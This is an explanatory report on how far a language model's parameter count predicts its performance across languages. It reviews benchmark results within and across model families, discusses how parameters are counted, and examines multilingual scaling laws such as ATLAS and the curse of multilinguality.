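# Does parameter count predict how well a language model handles many languages?

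## What do "parameter count" and "multilingual capability" mean?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. These models range from under a billion learned numbers, called parameters, to more than a trillion. Larger models usually score higher on tests in many languages, but there are large exceptions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E2B, a model small enough for a phone, scored 67.4% on an exam translated into 14 languages, while the company's 27-billion-parameter model from a year earlier scored 70.7%. E2B has about a fifth as many parameters as the older model, or less than a tenth, depending on how you count them.

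A token is the piece of text that a model predicts, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, and its vocabulary lists every token it can produce. A parameter, or weight, is a number inside the model that training adjusts. Most training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Post-training covers all later training: instruction tuning on examples of requests and answers, preference tuning toward responses that people rate highly, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

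Loss measures how badly a model predicts text held out from its training. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one tenth, the loss would be 2.30.

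### Total, active and embedding parameters

A model's size can be given as its total, active or embedding parameters. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 26B-A4B lists 25.2 billion total parameters, meaning all the model's learned weights, and 3.8 billion active parameters, the weights used to process any one token. The two figures differ because this is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. The embedding table accounts for 740 million parameters. It stores a row of about 2,800 numbers for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row whenever that token appears.

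Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters roughly determine how much computation each token requires. It is less clear which of them predicts test scores. On the translated exam above, 26B-A4B scored 86.3%, between the family's 12B model (83.4%) and its 31B model (88.4%). Both of those are dense models, which use all of their layers' weights for every token. The 26B-A4B score fits the pattern for total parameters, but in active parameters the model is closer to E4B, which scored almost ten points lower (76.6%).

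Parameter counts also depend on whether embeddings are included. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion total parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active excluding the input embeddings and 3.75 billion including them. One model in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has 69 billion parameters, but 31.4 billion of them are in embedding tables for short runs of tokens. Its active count, which excludes embedding tables, is 3.8 billion, the same as for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has little more than a third as many total parameters. Similarly, the "E" in E2B stands for "effective", and the model has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion when each layer's lookup table is counted.

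Embeddings usually take up a larger share of the parameters in multilingual models, because more languages and scripts need a larger vocabulary. The Indic model has 32,000 added tokens, each with a row of 2,688 numbers in the input table and another in the output table, which comes to 172 million parameters. That is about half a percent of a 32-billion-parameter model, but the share is much larger in small models. According to the counts in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), embeddings make up 30% of the 1B model and about 5% of the 27B model. Two small models of the same nominal size can therefore differ considerably in how many parameters they have outside the embeddings.

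### Predicting text, answering questions, matching English

"Multilingual capability" is just as loose a term. It can mean that a model predicts text in a language well, that it answers questions correctly in that language, or that it does as well there as in English. Loss measures prediction directly, but loss per token is not directly comparable across languages because tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, varies so much between them. Question answering is usually measured by in-language accuracy, the share of questions in the tested language that the model answers correctly. The English gap is a model's score in English minus its score on matched tasks in another language.

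These measures can lead to different conclusions even about two models of equal size. Apertus-8B, from a Swiss public project, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both have about eight billion parameters. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Apertus-8B did so for 95.3% of the Czech pairs and 89.7% of the Dutch ones, Qwen3-8B for only 79.1% and 75.7%. But Qwen3-8B did better on the school and professional exams in 91 languages in *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026). Its average in-language accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 38.0% for Apertus-8B and 25% for guessing. Yet the two models' English gaps are almost the same, 4.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.6 for Apertus-8B, because Apertus-8B also did poorly on the English versions. The exam format may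 explain some of Apertus-8B's low scores, since the model had to write the letter of the right option, which takes instruction-following as well as knowledge.

A model's performance in a language also depends heavily on the language's resource level, meaning how much digital text exists in it. Most developers do not publish the make-up of their training text, so researchers use the public web as a stand-in. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) ranks languages by their frequency in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and labels the least frequent 60% low-resource, the next 30% mid-resource and the top 10% high-resource. Such labels are relative, so a language may change groups simply because a different study covers a different set of languages.

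### What the tests measure and what they miss

The most common multilingual test is an exam translated from English. MMMLU, used in the Gemma examples above, covers 14 languages, and the similar Global MMLU covers 42. Every language gets the same questions, so the English gap is easy to compute. But Romanou and colleagues classify the content of both exams as US-centric, so a high score in Hindi shows that a model can handle American exam material in Hindi but gives little evidence of whether it can answer questions about India. Translation errors also lower the model's score.

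Exams originally written in the language avoid those faults, but they can also test local knowledge. A model may get a question from a local driving test wrong because it handles the language badly or because it never encountered the rule, and the score alone doesn't show which. On any multiple-choice test, a model can sometimes reach the answer by elimination, and the result doesn't show whether it could write a decent paragraph in the language.

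Grammar pairs require little factual knowledge. Jumelet and colleagues built more than 128,000 of them in 101 languages by taking real sentences and breaking the agreement between subject and verb, as in "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. The pairs test what linguists call formal competence, or command of a language's rules and regularities, rather than the functional competence that exams require. They cover only agreement and are heavily weighted toward Indo-European languages.

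They are also easy for models in languages with plenty of text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the benchmark as fairly simple, since one-language models with just 125 million parameters average 95.8% on European languages. Scores that high leave little room for improvement from extra parameters. Güven and colleagues built their pairs around a rarer and harder phenomenon, the use of words like "anymore", which fit in "She does not drink milk anymore" but not in "She drinks milk anymore".

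Scores also depend on how researchers test the model. They can compare the probabilities it assigns to sentences, or ask it whether a sentence is correct. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites experiments in English in which post-trained models retained grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in chat. A low score on explicit error detection therefore may not mean that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. In *M-GATE* (2026), professional linguists wrote errors that depend on features absent from English and kept the hardest items. Most of the 53 models performed near chance.

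M-GATE also tests translation by translating text into the language and back, then checking whether the meaning is preserved. This requires no local exam material, which is an advantage for languages with few tests. But a bad result does not show which of the two translations failed, and unnatural phrasing in the first can go unnoticed if the final text has the right meaning.

Agent tasks, the newest kind of test, require a model to carry out a job with software tools. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translates a set of these tasks into ten languages. The agents work on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and an automatic checker compares their actions with the required ones. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points when each had three tries. The paper attributes 55% of the gap to the agents and the rest to the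 test itself, with 35% due to defects in the translations and 10% to the checker.

### Comparing models of different sizes

The ideal experiment would train the same design on the same text several times, changing only the parameter count. This is very expensive at full scale, and much of the evidence comes from existing models. The best substitute is a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases with largely the same design and training recipe.

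Models from different families differ in almost everything. Gemma 4 31B scored 88.4% on MMMLU, nearly 18 points above Gemma 3 27B. The two models are similar in size, so size can hardly explain the gap. The newer model had new training and, unlike the older one, wrote out its reasoning before answering. The Gemma 4 models share a tokenizer and most of their recipe, so the five-point gap between the 31B and 12B models is better evidence about size. It isn't perfect evidence, because the 12B model takes in images and sound differently.

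Jumelet and colleagues applied the same logic statistically. They fitted a regression to the scores of 42 models and gave each family its own baseline, so the estimated effect of size depended only on differences between models in the same family. That estimate was clearly positive.

Siblings often differ in more than size, however, because developers tend to train the larger ones on more text. Google DeepMind published the amounts for Gemma 3, along with scores on Global MMLU-Lite, a shorter version of the translated exam:

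| Gemma 3 model | Training tokens | Global MMLU-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion | 34.2 |
| 4B | 4 trillion | 54.5 |
| 12B | 12 trillion | 69.5 |
| 27B | 14 trillion | 75.1 |

From 1B to 4B, the score rises by 20 points, but the training text also doubles, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from size. The step from 12B to 27B isolates size better, because parameters more than double while the text grows by only a sixth. The score rises by 5.6 points in that step, which may understate the effect of size, since gains tend to shrink as scores climb. Google DeepMind also used distillation, training all four models to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher model. Some of a small Gemma's ability may therefore come from the teacher's parameters, which aren't included in the small model's count.

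Differences in multilingual scores could come from size, architecture, training data or tuning. If size explains them, larger models should beat smaller ones by similar margins in every family, and models of equal size should do about equally well whoever built them. If architecture matters, models with equal parameter counts and equal training text should still differ, for instance because of how they use experts or how their tokenizers split a script. If data explains the differences, scores should follow the amount and quality of text in each language, so a small model trained on plenty of Estonian should beat a large one trained on very little. Tuning is the easiest to isolate, because ordinary post-training leaves the parameter count unchanged, so size can't explain any difference between a model's scores before and after it. All four explanations may well be partly true, so some studies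 estimate several factors together, often in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure.

Researchers can run these comparisons only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts. A June 2026 leaderboard in the Gemma 4 report lists 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters for the open-weight GLM 5.1, but only dashes for the model in first place, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models do not always come with full information about their training data. The same report breaks Gemma 4's parameters down to the embedding table but does not give the number of training tokens. Romanou and colleagues had to leave closed models out of their analysis of size, although all four they tested had higher in-language accuracy than any open-weight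 model. The best closed model led the best open one by 12.4 points, so outsiders cannot check how size affects the strongest multilingual systems.

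## Do larger models score higher across languages?

Google's PaLM models gave early evidence that larger models score higher across languages. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) describes a test of 250 grade-school math problems that professional translators translated from English into ten other languages, including German, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. Each problem came after six worked examples with the reasoning written out in the same language. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 4.0% of the problems on average, the 62-billion model 20.0% and the 540-billion model 48.1%.

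This comparison isolates size better than most later ones, because all three models had the same amount of training text in each language. Accuracy also rose in languages that made up very little of PaLM's training text. Swahili was only 0.005% of the text, yet accuracy in Swahili rose from 2.4% to 9.6% and then to 35.2% as the models got larger. Bengali was 0.006% of the text, and the largest model scored 46.0% in it, close to its 46.4% in French. The researchers concluded that large models can to some extent transfer knowledge from languages with plenty of text to languages with little.

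They also described multilingual reasoning as an "emergent" ability, one that appears only above a certain model size. But the scores may exaggerate how sudden the improvement was. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a single wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, would solve about 6% of four-step problems. At 80% per step, it would solve 41%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a jump in the final score.

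Prompting affected scores about as much as size did. When the 540-billion-parameter model answered without writing out its steps, it solved 18.6% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 62-billion-parameter model solved with steps. Writing the steps in English instead of the problem's language raised the larger model's score from 48.1% to 51.3%, and translating the problem into English first raised it to 55.0%.

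### Gains within a family

Unlike grade-school math, the exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected for INCLUDE-2.0 often require knowledge of a particular country. The benchmark has more than 220,000 questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, 32 of them from Africa and 14 from India. About 78% of the questions come from newly collected, unpublished material, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Each question has four options, and the model may reason before it answers. The overall score gives every language equal weight, so the 130 questions in Slovak count as much as the 24,102 in Persian.

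The table shows in-language accuracy for the five open-weight families with more than one size in the main results. Llama comes from Meta and Aya Expanse from the Canadian company Cohere. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the models' exact parameter counts.

| Family | Parameters | In-language accuracy (%) | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 45.1, 55.6, 59.9 | 7.1, then 3.6 |
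| Qwen 3 | 8B, 14B, 32B | 54.5, 57.3, 58.6 | 3.3, then 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 34.7, 54.5 | 6.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B, 32B | 39.4, 48.0 | 4.3 |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 38.0, 38.5 | 0.2 |

The larger model scores higher in all five families, but the gain per doubling of parameters ranges from about seven points to almost nothing. In both families with three sizes, the second increase in size adds less than the first. For Gemma 3, part of the first gain may come from training text, which tripled between the 4B and 12B models but grew little after that. However, diminishing returns to size would produce the same pattern, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

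Romanou and colleagues also estimated the effect of size with a regression, using only questions whose answer is the same everywhere, such as mathematics. They added models as small as 0.27 billion parameters and let each family have its own baseline and slope. The average effect of size was clearly positive. The slopes, in log-odds per unit of log parameter count, were 0.08 for Apertus, 0.32 for Qwen, 0.34 for Llama and 0.57 for Gemma. They found no reliable evidence that larger models also narrow the English gap.

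Güven and colleagues tested 12 multilingual models on grammar, using 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, and every larger model also outscored the smaller ones in its family. The four Gemma 3 models, from 1B to 27B, averaged 87.9%, 93.5%, 96.5% and 97.9%. Qwen 3 rose from 85.4% at 8B to 90.9% at 32B, Llama 3.1 from 88.5% at 8B to 94.6% at 70B, and Apertus from 94.4% at 8B to 96.8% at 70B.

Almost none of this improvement came in English, where even the 1B Gemma model scored 98.1%. In Slovak, the same model scored 74.8% and the 27B model scored 95.6%. Llama 3.1's Slovak score rose from 68.0% to 84.4%. The averages are only approximate, because each language counts equally and some have very few pairs, such as Indonesian with six.

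Moral judgments are an exception to the pattern. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models were given descriptions of actions and asked for a moral verdict, usually whether the action was acceptable. The scores measure agreement with human judgments from 0 to 1, using weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer.

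Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models improved in most languages as their size increased from 2B to 27B, with the largest gains in Arabic and Hindi. Gemma 4's English and Spanish scores held steady or rose slightly with size, but its Arabic and Hindi scores fluctuated, and the 26B model scored below some smaller ones. On Arabic questions about moral duties, the 12B model scored 0.91 and the 26B model scored 0.11, while in English they scored 0.91 and 0.94.

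A model that scores 0.11 on questions with two possible answers has probably reversed its answers systematically or written them in a form the scoring program could not read. The score is hard to attribute to weak Arabic, because random guessing would score around 0.5. It is also unclear whether the 26B model should count as the larger one, since it is a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters than the dense 12B model.

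### Reversals between families

Parameter count predicts scores much less well when the models come from different developers. Gemma 3 4B scored 45.1% on INCLUDE-2.0, ten points above Llama 3.1 8B. It also beat Apertus-70B, which has 16 times as many parameters and scored 38.5%. Qwen 3 8B scored 54.5%, which was 19.8 points above Llama 3.1 8B and equal to Llama 3.1 70B.

Some of that difference may come from Qwen 3 8B reasoning for longer before each answer. Romanou and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for the families that offer it, which include Qwen 3 but not Llama 3.1 or Gemma 3. This can't explain why Gemma 3 4B beat Llama 3.1 8B, since neither had that option.

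On the grammar pairs, Güven and colleagues found that scores cluster by model family more than by size. Gemma 3 4B scored higher than Qwen 3 32B (93.5% against 90.9%), and Apertus-8B almost matched Llama 3.1 70B (94.4% against 94.6%). Even the 1B Gemma model beat Qwen 3 8B. The researchers suspect that training data explains the pattern, since the developers of Gemma and Apertus both prioritized wide language coverage, and about 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is not in English. Their results for Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on a single language, also support this explanation. The Goldfish models with a gigabyte of training text averaged 94.8%, slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B.

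How well models handled rare languages also depended on model family. Accuracy rose significantly with a language's frequency in Common Crawl for the Aya, Llama and Qwen models, but not for Gemma and Apertus.

However, the best family depends on the test. Apertus-8B beat even Qwen 3 32B on grammar, but it scored far below Qwen 3 8B on exams. A large difference between families on one test therefore doesn't mean that one family is better at languages in general.

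In the moral judgments, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher overall score than OLMo-2-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that learned mainly from English text. On everyday moral questions, OLMo-2-32B scored higher than Llama in English (0.98 versus 0.85) but much lower in Arabic (0.22 versus 0.60) and Hindi (0.13 versus 0.71). OLMo's lowest scores are again far below what guessing would produce, so unreadable answers may have contributed. Farid and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 27B had the highest overall score, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

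### How much of the variation does size explain?

For this report, we calculated the correlation between parameter count and in-language exam accuracy on INCLUDE-2.0 across model families. We used 16 open-weight models with 3.35 to 70.6 billion parameters: the 12 in the table above, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Mistral 7B and Tiny Aya Global. Cohere released four versions of Tiny Aya, all the same size, and we included only Global.

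Let $x_i$ be the natural logarithm of model $i$'s parameter count in billions and $y_i$ its accuracy in percent. A logarithm suits the purpose because it treats every doubling as an equal step. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} \approx \frac{78.2}{\sqrt{13.25 \times 1724}} \approx 0.52$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The square of $r$ gives the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the data accounts for, here about 27%. The line rises by 4.1 points per doubling of size.

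Without Apertus-70B, the correlation rises to 0.72, the share to 52% and the slope to 6.1 points per doubling. Leaving out any other single model gives a share between 19% and 31%. Apertus-70B has so much influence because it is one of only two models near 70 billion parameters and scored 16 points below the other.

The 27% is not a stable estimate. With only 16 models, many from the same families, removing a single unusual result can nearly double it. It also depends on the range of sizes tested. Adding several models below one billion parameters would probably raise it, since very small models tend to do badly. It is safer to conclude that accuracy rises with size across these families, but that size leaves about half the variation unexplained even without Apertus-70B. The variation that size does "explain" may not be due to size, because larger models are often trained on more text as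 well.

### Can the test explain the Apertus score?

Dropping Apertus-70B would be reasonable if its score mostly reflected a fault in the measurement. One possible fault is the answer format. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the letter of the chosen option between two tags. Because models often deviated from this, the researchers changed the scoring program to accept looser forms as well, such as a bare letter or a sentence naming the answer. The program counted anything it still could not read as wrong.

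Format alone would explain the gap between Apertus-70B and Llama 3.1 70B only if about 29% of Apertus's answers were unreadable, assuming that all of Llama's answers were readable and that the two models are equally accurate on readable answers. That failure rate would be very high under the looser scoring, but a lower one could still explain part of the gap.

Reasoning settings explain very little. On questions that involve a particular region, turning on extended reasoning raised Apertus-70B's in-language accuracy from 38.3% to 39.6% and lowered its accuracy on the English versions from 40.8% to 39.7%.

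Poor command of the languages is also an unlikely cause. Apertus-70B averaged 96.8% on the grammar pairs of Güven and colleagues, second only to Gemma 3 27B, and that test doesn't require following instructions. It also scored only 43.9% on the exams in English, just above Apertus-8B at 42.6%. The remaining explanations are a lack of factual knowledge and difficulty answering exam questions as instructed.

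Comparing the model's probabilities for the four options would help separate these, because the model would not have to write an answer. Romanou and colleagues decided against that method, partly because the probabilities are not available for several closed models. Without such a test, there is no good reason to exclude Apertus-70B, and the correlation is best reported both with and without it.

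### Which knowledge grows with size?

Larger models do not gain equally on all questions. INCLUDE-2.0 has four kinds, which depend on how the answer relates to a place:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in physics or mathematics.
- Region-conditional questions, such as one about a speed limit, have different answers in different countries.
- Region-anchored questions ask for a widely documented fact about a place, such as a major historical event.
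- Region-embedded questions ask for facts found mainly in local or specialist sources, for example about folk customs or traditional instruments.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, which matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time in a sample of 100 questions.

Every model did worse on locally held facts than on widely documented ones. The average drop was about 14 points for both the open-weight models and the four closed ones. In-language accuracy on these two kinds of question also shows what larger models gain:

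| Model | Widely documented facts (%) | Locally held facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 45.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 57.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 61.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.7 | 43.1 |

In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, the larger model gained much more on widely documented facts than on local ones. Aya Expanse's gains, for instance, were 14.4 and 3.5 points. This is likely because local facts rarely appear in training text, and extra parameters can't help a model learn facts missing from that text. Qwen 3 is an exception, gaining 1.1 points on widely documented facts and 4.3 on local ones.

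Models can improve on local facts without growing much. Gemma 4 31B scored 57.0% on these facts, ten points above Gemma 3 27B, with only about a fifth more parameters. This comparison slightly favors Gemma 4, which had extended reasoning turned on. Within Gemma 3, a gain that large took a sixfold increase in size. The closed models scored higher still, from 62.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 75.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so models can evidently learn many of these facts.

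Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models together score no better than chance on it, both in the original language and in English. Of the questions about widely documented and locally held regional facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was much higher for Ghana (34.2%) and Nigeria (30.0%), which each had thousands of questions.

These figures probably overstate how much knowledge is missing. On about half of the knowledge-dark questions from Ghana, the models scored significantly below chance, so many of them chose the same wrong option. They may have learned the same error, but a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect. Size may still help on these questions, since one or two large models could answer correctly even when the group score is low.

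Larger models also do better on grammar that simple word patterns do not reveal. Güven and colleagues tested their sentence pairs on a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often short sequences occur. They then compared each language model's accuracy on the pairs the 5-gram model got right with its accuracy on the pairs it got wrong. The difference was 13.1 points for Gemma 3 1B and shrank with each larger Gemma 3 model, to 2.8 points for the 27B. The same happened in the other model families with several sizes.

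Much of that narrowing, however, arises because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Gemma 3 1B got 7.5% of the easier pairs and 20.6% of the harder ones wrong, almost three times as many. The 27B model made far fewer mistakes, at 1.1% and 3.9%, but its error rate was still more than three times as high on the harder pairs. All the models also did worse when more words separated an item like "anymore" from the negation it needs, though the correlation was weaker in larger models.

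### Does the same ranking hold in every language?

An average over 91 languages could hide many in which the larger models have no advantage. Romanou and colleagues checked the overall ranking by comparing it with a separate ranking of all their models, closed ones included, in each language. The median rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones, so the models came in nearly the same order in most languages.

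The lowest correlations were mostly in African languages with little digital text. In Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia and Kenya, the correlation was 0.007. Gemma 3 4B scored highest in Oromo with 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 23.3%. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models overall, scored highest in Tangale and Jju, two languages of Nigeria, with about 34% in each. When even the best models score this close to chance, their order is largely luck and is weak evidence about the effect of size.

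## Why would covering more languages need more parameters?

Each language has its own words, spellings and grammar, and a model must store them all in one fixed set of weights. If those weights are already fully used, learning Tamil will make the model worse at Polish. Based on this capacity argument alone, we would expect a model for 100 languages to need many more parameters than a model for ten.

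But languages also overlap. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their grammar and vocabulary, and facts such as the boiling point of water are the same in both, so a model can store some information once and use it in several languages. The number of extra parameters a new language needs therefore depends on how far cross-lingual transfer (the benefit to one language of training on another) offsets interference (the harm such training can do).

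### The curse of multilinguality

In 2019, Facebook researchers introduced XLM-R, a model that covers 100 languages. They trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Adding languages improved results at first, especially for languages with little text, but beyond a certain point results got worse for all of them. The researchers called this decline the curse of multilinguality.

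A shortage of parameters is only one possible reason a model might get worse at each language as more are added. If the total amount of training is fixed, each added language leaves less training text for the others. And when more languages share a vocabulary, the tokenizer splits their words into more pieces.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, designed an experiment that excludes both alternatives. They trained more than 10,000 small models across 252 target languages, about 2,000 of them on the target language alone and the rest on the target language plus ten others. Each target language kept the same tokenizer and the same amount of text in every comparison, so neither could explain a change in the results. They reported each result as the amount of target-language text a one-language model would need to predict that language equally well.

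Adding text from other languages improved performance in languages with only a million tokens of their own. In the largest models, 100 million added tokens from similar languages had the same effect as 33% more text in the target language, and the same amount from dissimilar languages had the effect of 22% more. In the smallest models, the benefit was equivalent to at most 12% more text. For languages with a billion tokens, adding other languages hurt performance. Another billion tokens from ten other languages did as much harm as deleting 63% of the target text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

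Limited capacity is the most likely cause, because the amount of target-language text never shrank and the larger models lost less. But among languages with plenty of text, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. That result fits the explanation poorly, because similar languages should need less capacity if they can use the same weights.

The largest of these models had about 45 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of Gemma 3 1B. Chang and colleagues still extrapolated to much larger models, arguing that one with enough capacity for tens of high-resource languages would be too large to be practical, and that a separate model for each language would be far more efficient.

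### A scaling law for the number of languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured the effect at larger sizes. The study comprises 774 training runs with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages, and adjusted the loss so that it would not depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

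In 120 of the runs they varied the number of languages. They put together 12 mixtures of between 4 and 50 languages, gave every language in a mixture the same amount of text, and trained models of many sizes on each. They then fitted a scaling law that predicts the loss in any one of the languages:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in the language in question. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. The loss has three parts:

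- $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since no model can predict every word that a person will write.
- $A K^{\phi}/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss from having too few parameters. It shrinks as the model grows. If $\phi$ is positive, it rises with the number of languages, as the capacity argument predicts.
- $B K^{\psi}/D^{\beta}$ is the loss from having too little text. If $\psi$ is negative, it falls as languages are added, because text in the other languages partly substitutes for text in this one.

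The estimates were $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$, so both effects are mild. Doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by 8% ($2^{0.11} \approx 1.08$) and lowers the text term by 3%. The law accounts for at least 87% of the variation in loss, and separate fits for eight languages gave similar values.

### How many more parameters?

Suppose a developer wants to cover $r$ times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. The cheapest way, according to the law, is to return each of the two terms to its old value. In the capacity term, $K^{\phi}$ has grown by a factor of $r^{\phi}$, so $N^{\alpha}$ must grow by the same factor. The same reasoning applies to the text term, which gives

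$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D'}{D} = r^{\psi/\beta}$$

where $N'$ and $D'$ are the new values. The total text is the text per language times the number of languages, so it grows by $r \times r^{\psi/\beta}$. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times total text.

For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate that a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 times the compute. Longpre and Ebrahimi's blog post *ATLAS* (2026) has the figures for twice as many languages, and those for ten times as many follow from the same exponents:

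| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 0.83 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 0.69 times | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times | 0.53 times | 9.3 times |

Parameters therefore need to grow much more slowly than the number of languages. Covering a hundred times as many languages would take only about three times the parameters, although that is well beyond the range the study tested. Language coverage alone would then be far from enough to justify the size differences between today's models, which often exceed tenfold.

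Multilingual models also compare better on these figures than Chang and colleagues expected. Training four separate models of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original compute. Training one joint model takes about the same, at 3.8 times. The joint model also needs much less memory, since it has 1.4 times the original parameters and the four separate models have four times as many in total. In use, however, the joint model needs about 1.4 times as much computation per token as one of the smaller models.

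### A shortage of parameters or a shortage of text?

In the training runs, loss rose with the number of languages when the total amount of text stayed the same. The increase was smaller in larger models, and enlarging the model reduced it more than adding text did. But the increase has two causes, because each language gets both less text and a smaller share of the weights.

The multipliers above imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45 and $\beta$ about 0.15, so in a model that reaches its loss with the least possible compute, the law's text term is about three times as large as its capacity term. If such a model covers four times as many languages with the same parameters and total text, both terms rise by about 16%. About three quarters of the added loss comes from having less text per language, and a quarter from crowding in the weights.

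If each language instead keeps as much text as before, the capacity term still rises by 16%, but the text term falls by 5%. Since the text term is three times as large, the two changes almost cancel. A developer with enough text in every new language would therefore hardly need a larger model. Making the model 1.4 times as large still takes slightly less training compute, because the developer can then use almost a third less text per language.

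The near-cancellation depends on the starting point and on fitted numbers that have errors. Developers often train small models on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models take less compute to run. Gemma 3 1B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. In a model like that, the text term is small and most of the avoidable loss comes from the capacity term, so extra languages should do more harm and extra parameters should help more.

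### The cost of a multilingual vocabulary and mixture

Longpre and colleagues also looked for what they call a compute-efficiency tax, the extra compute a multilingual model needs to match a one-language model. They compared three setups in six languages. The first used text and a vocabulary from a single language. The second also used text from one language, but with a multilingual vocabulary. The third used the multilingual vocabulary and text from a mixture of 420 languages, in which English made up 5% of the text and no other language made up more than 1.4%.

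Both multilingual setups were generally less efficient, most clearly in English. The researchers attribute this to English helping other languages more than they help English. They do not give a single figure for the drop in efficiency, which seems to vary under the formulas they fitted. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of English text, the formulas predict a loss of 0.86 with an English vocabulary and 0.91 with a multilingual one. The equivalent figures for Chinese are 1.55 and 1.60, but for French the two are about equal.

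Some of this drop in performance probably has little to do with the model's weights. A multilingual vocabulary has fewer entries for English, so it tends to split English text into more tokens. The same 100 billion tokens then contain less English text.

### What happens when languages get unequal shares?

The law comes from mixtures in which every language gets the same amount of text, which no developer could manage with hundreds of languages. The mixtures with up to 24 languages also contain only widely written ones, such as German, Japanese and Turkish, while the 50-language mixture adds Bambara, Ewe and Guarani. These have so little text on the web that giving them equal shares would require a lot of repetition, which the law doesn't account for. Some of the apparent effect of adding languages may therefore be due to the particular languages added last.

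Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic mixtures in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English and the rest in between 25 and 400 other languages. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and losses in the other languages barely changed.

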